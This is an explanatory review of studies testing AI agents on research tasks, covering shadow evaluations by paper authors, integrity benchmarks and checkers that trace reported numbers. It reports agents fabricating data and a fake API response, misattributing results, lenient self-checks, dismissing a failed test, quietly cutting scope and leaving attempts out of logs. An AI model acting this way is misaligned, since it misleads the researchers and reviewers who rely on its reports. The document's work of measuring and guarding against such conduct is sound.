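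One model and one task lowered the overall rates. GPT-5.2 never made up data in its 18 repeated runs, according to Yang and colleagues' detailed results, although they write that all seven models did. One of the three tasks also included a week of real data, which agents could analyse honestly. In the other two tasks, the remaining six models made up data in all 36 runs with the pressure and in 33 of 36 without it.

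Yang and colleagues found that agents often disclosed a problem in the limitations section but left the main findings and recommendations unchanged. Someone who reads only the summary would still act on invented data.

Agents sometimes made up the supporting files as well. One task required them to send interviews to an outside AI service, but they had no key for it. Qwen wrote the service's reply itself, including a realistic message number and usage figures, and saved it as if it were genuine. The report matched this file, so a reviewer could detect the fabrication only by checking where the file came from, for instance in the log of commands the agent ran.

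A model's good record on short tasks like these may not carry over to whole papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest cases of misconduct in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, yet Claude Code, running the related model Opus 4.6, reported results that disagreed with its files in 46 percent of its ResearchArena papers. The two studies count different things, and some of those disagreements may have been careless errors. But a paper contains hundreds of numbers and takes many hours of work, so an agent has far more chances to go wrong than in a short task with one trap.

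## Agents given research questions whose answers were not yet public

The agents in ResearchArena chose their own research questions. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that when agents do this, a weak paper may reflect a poor idea, poor execution, or both. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed part of this ambiguity by supplying the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

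### Why the papers were unpublished and their authors did the grading

An agent can look up a published answer or remember it from training, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether it did. The LessWrong post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (2026) tested whether models could guess the hidden experiments of four recent papers. The post at first listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised one of the papers, until a reader pointed out that the model was released two months before the paper. In a second check, models had to name each paper's authors. Three models got four of the five names right for one paper, but those four people had also written a well-known earlier paper on a related subject, so the models could have guessed. Testing agents on an unpublished paper largely avoids this problem.

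Grading is also difficult, because no program can score an open-ended question the way one scored the nine agents working on weak-to-strong supervision. The usual alternative is blind peer review, but its verdicts are unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which separate NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed in a second round. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. Researchers who wrote an unpublished paper have spent months on its question, so they can judge in detail whether an agent made progress.

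### The two questions

The first paper, which Kirgis and colleagues call Personas, is about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Fine-tuning a model to be cheerful, for example, shifts its weights in some direction. If each trait has its own direction, researchers might be able to combine these directions.

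The second paper, TabPFN, concerns models that make predictions from tables of data without retraining. Their accuracy can fall when new data differ from the examples they were given, and people may not notice until the correct answers arrive. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has fallen, but not when the data change in harmless ways. The alarm also had to rely on a property specific to this kind of model.

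Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. Each had $3,000 in model credits, a separate budget for GPUs, and five days, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six. The agents could search the web and hand work to subagents, which start with a fresh conversation. One subagent acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. Apart from handling practical matters such as credentials, people intervened three times: to fix a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline, and to ask for a more readable paper.

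### Successful engineering and two rejections

| Grade from the original authors | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1–6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The agents did the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, the TabPFN agent found and fixed the problem. Nine of the 11 collaborators Kirgis and colleagues polled before the runs had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

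The agents' reporting was also much better than in ResearchArena, where reported results often did not match the files. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and the raw model output and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agents, which were instructed to double-check their work, caught all five. Some inconsistencies remained, though. For example, Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, noticed that the main text and an appendix gave different rules for setting off the alarm.

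Both reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents went wrong in how they tested these hypotheses and in what they concluded when the tests failed.

### Ideas rejected on weak evidence

The Personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. After a quick test of the first gave some positive results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It had also aimed to show that a trait would carry over to behaviour it had not trained, but dropped this when an early test found no effect.

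The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Until its final set of experiments, it used real tables that it had altered to imitate a change in the data. Only the final set used data that had really changed.

Small experiments often miss real effects. If, for example, a quick test has a 30 percent chance of detecting that an idea works, an agent that tests each idea once will discard a good idea 70 percent of the time. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, so hasty rejections pushed them towards their least interesting ones.

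The TabPFN agent then presented its failures as a discovery, concluding that the inner workings of these models offer no useful warning signal. Nguyen called this "proof by example", because the failure of a few signals does not show that all others would fail. In his experience, the signals the agent tried do not work, so its narrow result is probably right. But it had much too little evidence for the general claim, which was one of the paper's main contributions.

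The agent also recommended an alarm that used only the model's predictions. On artificial changes, the alarm had an AUC of 0.76, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and beat two published methods. On real changes, its AUC was only 0.60, and the paper did not compare it with those methods there. Nguyen considered the alarm a repeat of earlier work.

The main measure of a trait in the Personas paper was partly circular. The agent fine-tuned a model on text typical of a trait, then counted how many words in the model's output came from a list of words typical of that trait. A model that learned only the vocabulary would score well. The agent also chose its five traits by hand, and according to David Africa, who reviewed the paper, the results did not hold when the agent added five more.

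Africa did find one result significant. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. But Africa suggested elsewhere in his review that the agent failed to produce emergent misalignment largely because its training sets were small. If so, this experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect.

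### Criticism that did not lead to better research

The agents' own reviewer found many of the same faults. It objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which was also Nguyen's main criticism. In the Personas paper, it criticised the hand-picked traits and asked how a fixed list of words could distinguish a wordy answer from one on a different topic. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision.

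The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which can stop readers from relying on a weak result but do not provide the missing evidence. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's honesty about its limitations but still gave it the lowest possible grade. Africa found the Personas paper so heavily hedged that it was often hard to see what the agent had done.

The agents did run some new experiments. After a first review score of 3 out of 10, the Personas agent ran the stronger tests the reviewer had asked for. It also compared its method with a rival on an equal training budget, which overturned its main claim. In the extra day, it spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed. But according to Kirgis and colleagues, neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first day. The agents could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the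 earlier failures, but they rarely used subagents this way. Cai and colleagues' results on programming tasks suggest that a fresh start might have helped.

The reviews may have been part of the problem. They mixed serious faults with many small ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. Most ended in "weak reject", a milder verdict than the experts gave, which may have led the agents to think revision would be enough. One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the same tool barely distinguished accepted from rejected human papers.

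Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use reliable AI reviews to train better research agents. They add that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. The reviewer's specific criticisms are better evidence of its ability than its verdicts are, although a long list of objections is likely to include some that an expert would also raise.

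### Unspent money and forgotten instructions

The Personas agent used just over a third of its model credits and the TabPFN agent about 40 percent, although both could check their spending at any time and were encouraged to use the rest. One of the agents declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues think that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

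GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with it in Codex. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, so it had little left for a larger test of the one it chose. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) also report that an agent built on GPT-5 was impatient and managed time and resources poorly when it had to find new methods for problems from five published papers.

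The two Opus agents also lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a limit of nine, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for this. Each agent had a prepaid review from refine.ink, the strongest outside tool available, but only one used it. Both agents also cut short the exploration period, although the rules allowed this if a subagent judged the exploration sufficient.

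The harness may have contributed to the forgetting. A bug forced it to restart the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the Personas agent's five times, and the agent lost some of what it had learned with each restart. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the two runs failed in similar ways despite the different numbers of restarts.

### Objections to the evaluation

The evaluation covers only two papers, and results can depend heavily on which papers are chosen. In *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, seven models together guessed all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another. Results varied more between papers than between models.

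The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Africa said in an aside that the agent's work missed the point of his own paper, but that he would leave this out of a formal review. Both graders also co-wrote the evaluation. But the AI reviewer, which had not seen the original papers, raised many of the same objections, so the graders' attachment to their own work can't explain all of the criticism.

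In the accompanying essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over whether AI will soon improve itself at explosive speed. They recruited collaborators with different views and would like people who disagree with them to join the core team in future. The team published the reviews but withheld the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs because the original paper was not yet public, so outsiders could fully check only the Personas run.

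It is also unclear how well people would have done in six days, since the original authors took months and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that each agent had to answer only one question from a paper, that the original authors helped set the budgets, and that the agents left much of the money unspent. The main criticisms were about poor choices rather than too few experiments. This is a good argument against just giving the agents more resources, but it does not show that people would have chosen better under the same deadline. The agents also had to deliver a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to present its failure as a finding.

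A better harness might also have prevented the failures. Of the 12 collaborators surveyed beforehand, three expected that if a run failed, a better harness would have prevented it, and eight thought it might have. The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol was meant to test this. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new, but it reported its negative result honestly and found a dataset that had really changed over time or between groups. This makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the main failures, though it was a single run on one question. The run is weaker evidence about forgotten instructions, because the Codex agent reread its instructions at every turn.

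### Simplified methods and false successes

Older agents were less cautious about their results. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro plan four machine-learning projects and Claude Code, running Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, carry them out. Three failed, partly because the agents abandoned the planned method when it became difficult.

One project studied planning when the same action can have different outcomes. It was supposed to combine a world model, which learns to predict what happens next, with a search through possible sequences of actions. Training was so slow that less than 1 percent of the steps finished in an hour. Claude Code then replaced the search with a simpler standard method, so the experiment no longer tested the original idea. The test was also too easy to show a difference between the new program and its competitor, because both avoided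 every catastrophe.

In another project, the agent wrongly claimed to have validated its hypothesis because the new program performed as well as the baseline, an existing method called Dreamer. The code had replaced the real rewards with zeros, so the part of the program that learns from rewards had nothing to learn. The baseline scored 95 percent below its published level, so matching it did not support the hypothesis. Another error kept the proposed training signal from reaching the part of the model it was supposed to improve.

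Trehan and Chopra attribute such false successes partly to agents judging an experiment by its written report instead of its raw logs. In both projects, a separate evaluation agent eventually identified the main problems. Trehan and Chopra suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them too optimistic, but did not test this.

In the fourth project, a failed idea led to a useful negative result. The agents tried to detect jailbreaks by giving a model the same prompt several times and measuring how much the meaning of its answers varied. The method missed 85 to 98 percent of harmful prompts. An agent then investigated why, and found that well-trained models often refuse in nearly identical words, so the detector classified those prompts as safe. This accounted for 73 to 97 percent of the misses. The paper offered an explanation that others could test, while the TabPFN agent had only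 a list of signals that did not work.

Agents4Science, a conference for papers with AI as first author, accepted the paper along with 47 of the 253 other valid submissions. But people had chosen the project because it was easy to carry out, caught faulty output the agents had missed, and toned down exaggerated claims.

The agents in the shadow evaluation were more honest about failure than those in Trehan and Chopra's study, perhaps because they used newer models or because they were told to check each other's work. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which mattered more. Trehan and Chopra identified the failures by observation in only four projects, so their study does not show how common such failures are.

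### Later tests of open-ended research

Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat shadow evaluations regularly, and their team wants to test models including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Other researchers have since examined newer agents with different kinds of graders. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models reviewed five agent-written papers and mostly judged them good enough for a workshop but not for a main conference. Their average ratings were 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. This pattern is similar to the one in the shadow evaluation, though the reviewers saw only the papers, so they could not check the results against the files.

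*Into the Unknown* also uses unanswered questions but draws on many more papers. Agents follow up published work in directions that its authors supplied and nobody had yet pursued. An AI judge with access to the files grades the agents' work against a detailed list of requirements. *Beyond fabrication* examines 135 papers from this benchmark, and none met every requirement.

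## 135 follow-up papers and where their numbers came from

The two shadow evaluations show how agents can go wrong, but two runs are too few to show how often they do. *Into the Unknown* (October 2026) is a better guide to frequency because nine agents each worked on the same fifteen research problems. None of the 135 resulting papers met the requirements, and 114 failed a check on whether the paper matched the work the agent had done. *Beyond fabrication*, from the same month, traced individual numbers in these papers back to the agents' files to find out what kind of error caused the failures.

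### Fifteen problems and three conditions

Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to fifteen of their own papers, on subjects from quantum computing to materials science. Some follow-ups required a method that beats an existing one, but about half were exploratory. In one of these, the agent had to work out which experiment would show how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

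The scientists also stated what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into task descriptions and detailed lists of criteria, and the scientists made 112 corrections to these. For example, one draft required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, and the final version required it on at least four.

The criteria fell under three conditions. Integrity required the paper's claims to match the code and logs. Completeness required the agent to submit everything the task asked for, such as a plan written before the experiments and a log for each random seed. The scientist's bar required the results that would make the follow-up a success. A paper passed a condition only if it met every criterion under it. The task description gave the agents all of these requirements.

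Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, could search the web and had no time limit. Agents often stopped with an incomplete paper, so the researchers restarted them up to five times and asked them to review their work. GPT-6 Astra then graded every paper four times, and a criterion counted as met if it passed in at least three gradings.

### What the judge found

| Agent | Papers that passed integrity (of 15) | Integrity criteria met | Other criteria met |
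|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 44% |

Requiring a paper to meet every integrity criterion is a strict rule. With about 18 criteria per paper, an agent that met each one 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass with only 15 percent of its papers (0.9¹⁸). The researchers therefore also counted the papers that met at least 90 percent of the criteria. GPT-6 Astra had 13, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 had nine each. The other six agents still had none, so the strict rule does not explain their failure.

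In 90 papers, the text and the code disagreed. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the record, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. In 23, the agent used held-out data during development. Only two papers presented results typed into the code as if a program had computed them, the kind of fabrication that made some ResearchArena papers worthless.

Only one of the 135 papers was complete. GPT-6 Astra wrote it, and it passed the integrity check but did not meet the scientist's standard. In 128 papers, required files or records were missing or inadequate. Much of this is poor record-keeping, but it makes the results harder to trust, because nobody can check an average over ten seeds without a log for each seed.

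A paper could also come close to meeting the scientist's success conditions without being reliable. Two of Fable 5's papers met at least 90 percent of the conditions, but none of its papers passed the integrity check, even under the looser rule.

More time did not seem to help. The median run lasted 2.3 hours for papers that passed integrity and 9.2 hours for those that failed, but the slow agents were mostly the weak ones. GPT-6 Astra typically took 1.3 hours and DeepSeek V4 Pro 19.5 hours. When *Beyond fabrication* accounted for differences between agents and between problems, the link between running time and integrity disappeared.

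### A checker that could not find the missing experiments

*Into the Unknown* inspected the logs of 64 papers to see how they went wrong. These came from an earlier set of 105 papers by seven agents, which did not include GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the strongest and third-strongest agents on integrity. Claude Opus 5 searched the logs for three behaviours that the researchers had chosen beforehand, and three of the researchers then checked each finding.

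The most common behaviour was lenient self-checking. In 58 of the 64 logs, the agent accepted a weak check as proof that its work was complete or correct. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and wrote this down instead of trying again. In 21, it replaced the required work with something smaller or easier.

Fable 5 provided the clearest example of lenient self-checking. It had to replace a mathematical function called a kernel in a quantum algorithm. It planned to test four families of kernels at two settings, 6 and 7, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments listed the families only at setting 7, so four of the experiments never started.

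More than 500 steps later, the agent wrote a checker to confirm that every experiment had finished. The checker took its list of expected experiments from the launcher, not from the plan. It reported that all 41 experiments on that list were complete, with no missing outputs, and the agent concluded that no experiments were outstanding.

The checker's code had no bug, but anything missing from the launcher's list was also missing from the list of expected results. The agent reran the check before finishing, but this could not reveal the gap. A comparison with the original plan would have revealed it.

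Other agents tested what was easy to test. GLM-5.3 declared a paper finished after it passed 21 of 21 checks, including one that the PDF had 11 pages, even though the description of the method was not where the task required it. Opus 4.8 set a test to allow a difference of at most 0.0001 between two versions of a formula. The test printed "FAIL" at 0.00012, but the agent attributed the excess to rounding and called the formula validated.

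When agents reduced the scope of their work, they often did so to save time they didn't need to save. GLM-5.3 had no deadline, but it trained a model of colour images with 16 filters instead of the required 64 because it expected the full experiments to take about 30 hours.

Accepting a missed requirement is harder to judge. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a new way to model the forces between atoms, but it did worse than the existing method on all three additional materials. After many attempts to improve it, Sol wrote a paper that reported the shortfall. This is much better than hiding it, and a human researcher might reasonably have stopped too. But the scientist had asked for an improvement, and Sol stopped looking for one while it still had time, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did.

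The 64 logs show that these behaviours are common, but not how much each contributed to the failures. A log counted even if the agent later corrected its mistake. Fable 5, for example, once announced that all 65 planned runs were complete while twelve were still in progress, then noticed and waited for them. All six logs without lenient self-checking came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the only one of these seven agents to pass integrity with any paper. That fits the idea that stricter checking leads to better papers, but Sol's other six logs did contain lenient self-checking, and Sol differs from the other agents in many ways.

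### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

*Into the Unknown* describes the 114 papers that failed integrity as "not honest". The judge's individual verdicts mostly suggest that the agents did the work but described it wrongly, rather than inventing results. Papers failed the criteria on whether they matched the code 52 percent of the time, and the criteria on typed-in results 1 percent of the time. In typical cases, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

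For *Beyond fabrication*, two annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand, without seeing any automatic verdict. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors. Of the 211 actual results, 158 were traceable, meaning that a result file gave that value for the quantity the paper described. The other 53 were not traceable: 47 appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, metric or run, and the annotators found no source for the remaining six.

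The sample overrepresented results that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 81 percent of unsupported numbers were misattributed. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for a new method, but that was the baseline's result. Another paper gave an error of 0.045 that was the standard deviation from a different experiment. Agents also presented the result of a single seed as an average over several.

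A misattributed number can mislead a reader as badly as an invented one, especially when a paper reports the baseline's result as the new method's. But copying a value from the wrong file is a record-keeping error, and a program that inserts results directly into the paper could largely prevent it. The six numbers without a source may not be invented either, since an agent may have calculated a value while writing and never saved it.

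### Why a search of the files proves little

Searching the agent's files for a reported number catches numbers that appear nowhere in them, but it misses misattributed numbers, which by definition are somewhere in the files. In the two labelled samples, the search accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers.

The files also contain so many numbers that almost any value appears in them. The researchers tested this by adding seven to the last digit of reported numbers, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590. Of the altered values, 88 percent still matched a number in the files.

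That result also weakens the evidence for misattribution. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, and invented numbers matched as often as the altered ones did, about 47 would have appeared in the files by chance. The actual count was also 47, so the count alone can't show whether a number was misattributed or invented.

How strongly a match suggests misattribution depends on what the two values measured. If a paper's result for a new method equals the baseline's result to four digits, the agent probably mixed them up. Other matches are less convincing. One paper reported that its method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, and the only match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. The researchers say few matches were unrelated in this way but don't give a number, so four in five is better read as an upper estimate of the misattributed share.

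### Matching the words around a number

The same researchers built a checker that compares the words around a number as well as its value. It uses no language model, so it gives the same answer every time. For a number in a sentence, it takes the nearby words, and for a number in a table, the row label, column heading and caption. It then finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value and compares the paper's words with the words in the entry's label and file name:

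score = shared words / √(different words in total × words in the paper's context)

Suppose the paper's context has nine words, the entry's label has four, and they share three. Together they have ten different words, so the score is 3 / √(10 × 9), or 0.32. The checker requires at least 0.12.

A match can still be accidental if the files contain many similar results with similar labels. The checker therefore creates ten decoys by raising and lowering the number's last digit by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and scores each one in the same way. It certifies the number only if it scores higher than all ten decoys.

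In one of the papers, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match was an entry of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38, more than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in its files. But the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. The annotators had labelled the first number traceable and the second misattributed.

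| | Traceable | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by the checker | 78 | 7 |
| Not certified | 80 | 46 |

Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92 percent) were traceable. It did about as well on papers not used to develop it, where 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. A certified number therefore very probably comes from the experiment the paper names, though that experiment may be badly designed.

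The drawback is that the checker certified only about 23 percent of the results in those new papers, after correction for the sampling. A missing certificate is also weak evidence that a number can't be traced, since 80 of the 126 uncertified numbers could be. Often the checker had found the right entry, but the sentence reported several results, and the extra words lowered the score.

The two parts of the checker guard against different errors. Comparing words excluded most of the misattributed numbers. The decoys did not make certification more accurate on the labelled numbers, but with them the checker certified 1.3 percent of deliberately altered values, down from 18.9 percent. They would therefore matter most with an agent that does invent results.

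Given the same evidence as the annotators, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95 percent of the traceable numbers, about twice as many as the checker. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted seven. Requiring both to accept a number was more reliable than using either alone. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted and that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 were traceable.

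FabScore, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, has a coding agent inspect and run the code behind each reported number or figure, then choose one of six verdicts, including "fabricated", "reproducible" and "unverifiable". Running the code can expose a value that no program produces, whereas a search of the saved files would miss it if the value happened to match something in them.

An agent can also record its sources as it writes. The system in *ScientistOne* (2026) links each sentence that contains a number to a line in the experiment log, and a program compares the two. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers passed, and most of the 12 failures were extraction errors. In the much larger project that Maier describes in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files.

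These records make an audit far easier, but a link can point to the wrong run. The comparison in *ScientistOne* also allows a difference of 5 percent, so 0.85 would count as matching 0.8749. A high pass rate therefore shows that the numbers agree with the lines the agent chose, and someone still has to check that those were the right lines.

### How traceable each agent's numbers were

*Beyond fabrication* ran its checker on 99 papers containing 14,577 numbers. On average, the checker certified 76 percent of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17 percent for each of the other seven agents.

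They attribute this gap to how traceable the numbers were, not to how easy the files were to read. In the labelled sample, the checker recognised about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents combined. But traceability cannot explain the whole gap. If the checker recognised only half of an agent's traceable numbers, it could certify at most about 54 percent of all that agent's numbers (0.5 / 0.92), even if every one were traceable. It certified 76 percent of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, so it must have recognised at least 70 percent of the traceable ones. Clearer labels or simpler sentences probably account for part of OpenAI's lead.

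The sample was also uneven. The checker could not process many papers with very large result files, and it covered only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers, which contained 113 numbers in total.

The judge rated Opus 5.5's integrity about as highly as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14 percent of Opus 5.5's numbers. The judge had an average of 2.4 criteria per paper on whether numbers were traceable, so it looked at only a few important numbers. Opus 5.5 may have reported its headline results correctly and been less careful with the rest. When the researchers read 14 of its uncertified numbers, they found that some were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, while others had been calculated by the agent during writing and not saved anywhere. They consider this explanation for the gap a hypothesis until someone labels a larger sample of Opus 5.5's numbers.

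### Whether the verdicts depend on the judge

The ranking may be biased because the judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded its own papers along with those of other models. Language models can recognise their own writing and sometimes prefer it. GPT-6 Astra is an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's two agents passed the integrity check most often.

To test this, *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again, with the same instructions and criteria but in a different harness. Opus 5.5 was also one of the nine agents, so it might favour Anthropic's models instead.

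| Agents' developer | Papers | Integrity criteria failed: GPT-6 Astra as judge | Integrity criteria failed: Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, so favouritism by GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to be the main reason for OpenAI's lead. The size of its lead over Anthropic's agents is less certain, since it was 13.2 points when GPT-6 Astra judged and 6.8 when Opus 5.5 did. One or both judges may have favoured their own company's models, but Opus 5.5's extra leniency towards Anthropic's agents could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

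The number of papers that pass depends much more on the judge. On integrity, Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 papers and GPT-6 Astra passed six. Opus 5.5 passed seven papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed. The researchers deliberately included papers in the 30 that had passed the first time, so the pass rate for all 135 would not necessarily double under Opus 5.5.

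The two judges agreed on about 81 percent of the individual integrity criteria. A paper fails if it fails any one criterion, so even a few disagreements can reverse a verdict. The same rule makes a single judge's verdict less stable when it grades a paper repeatedly. When 52 papers in *Into the Unknown* were each graded four times, GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5 percent of them, and Opus 5.5 did so for 69.2 percent.

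*Beyond fabrication* attributes the two judges' disagreement to a difference in how they judge, not to random variation, because each was highly consistent with itself. But the second judge, Opus 5.5, graded only four of the 30 papers more than once. Its record on the larger set of 52 suggests that some of its 12 passes might have been failures if it had graded those papers again.

It is also unclear which judge was closer to the truth, because no human expert ruled on the criteria where they disagreed. The scientists behind the problems did read papers by three of the agents, without knowing which agent wrote each one. GPT-6 Astra's verdicts matched all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had reached its goal. On scientific quality, the criteria covered 75 percent of the scientists' criticisms, and the judge agreed with 64 percent of those. This supports its verdicts on whether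 papers reached their goals, but the scientists' questions did not cover integrity. Because the comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, it shows which faults the judge missed but not how often the judge objected to something a scientist would have accepted.

Stronger models may also find more faults in the same papers. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how well AI checkers detect errors in studies that evaluate policies. Early reasoning models found about 30 percent of the errors. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, found 99 percent in the part of the test where each paper had a single error. If judges of agents' papers improve in the same way, pass rates could fall even if the papers stay the same or get better. Pass rates from different years would then be comparable only if the same judge graded both sets of papers.

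## What to check before relying on an agent's finding

The AI judges graded finished papers, when it was too late to recover a missing log or an unwritten plan. A small team that runs its own agents can start checking earlier. The table lists seven checks in the order the team would apply them. The first two have to be in place before the agent starts. The checks that need the most resources come last, so the team can save them for findings that have passed the others.

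| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the measure and the stopping rule | Choosing the measure, or the moment to stop, by the result | A badly chosen measure, or code that departs from the plan | An hour or two of a person's time |
| Log every attempt | Reporting the best of many tries as the only one | Faults that all the attempts share | Some storage and reading |
| Trace each number to its run | Invented and misattributed numbers | Accurate records of a bad experiment | A few percent more running time |
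| Re-run with fresh seeds | Luck in training | Bugs and leaked test data | Several more training runs |
| Test on data no agent has scored against | Methods that suit only the old test set | Flaws that both datasets share | Data that the team can use only once |
| Re-implement from the description | Bugs, and gaps in the description | A wrong method, clearly described | A few dollars and up to an hour |
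| Have a person read the claim against the evidence | Conclusions that go beyond the experiment | Errors in material the person has no time to read | Hours of an expert's time |

### A measure and a stopping rule

Before the agent sees any data, the team writes down what it will measure, how many runs it will compare and which result would count as success. For the image classifier, the rule might be to try at most 20 recipes, train the best one and the old one on eight new seeds each, and accept the new recipe if its average accuracy is at least 0.5 points higher. Specifying that trading volume be measured in dollars would have removed nearly all the disagreement about it among Gao and Xiao's agents. A person should write the rule, because the rules Claude Code wrote for itself gave little protection once the prompt told it which answer to prefer.

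Sometimes nobody can fix the number of tests in advance, because each result suggests the next test. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) describes POPPER, a system designed for this case. Its agents devise a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis, and it converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. POPPER then multiplies the e-values together as the tests proceed. If there is no effect, the running product has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however long the agents continue. Two tests with e-values of 4 and 5 would reach that threshold. The guarantee covers only chance, so a biased dataset can still produce a large product.

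An agent's code may also depart from a good plan. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reanalyse the records of 7,802 eyes that a London hospital had treated for a disease of the retina. In nine runs, the agent wrote its own statistical plan and then ran the analysis. The two best plans led to the worst analyses. In one, the plan was to model eyesight as a continuous number, but the code split it into categories and crashed. In the other, the plan left the number of injections out of the model, but the code included it. The run with the vaguest plan selected the right set of eyes.

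### A log of every attempt

The log should contain every command, seed and score, including those from abandoned attempts. The harness should write it, because an agent can leave things out. GPT-5.6 Sol left out its reruns in Epoch AI's test, and one of Wu and colleagues' agents reported results from a second attempt without mentioning that the first had crashed.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research and found that 83 percent release their code, but only 38 percent release the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. With only the code, a reader can repeat the final experiment but can't tell how many others came before it.

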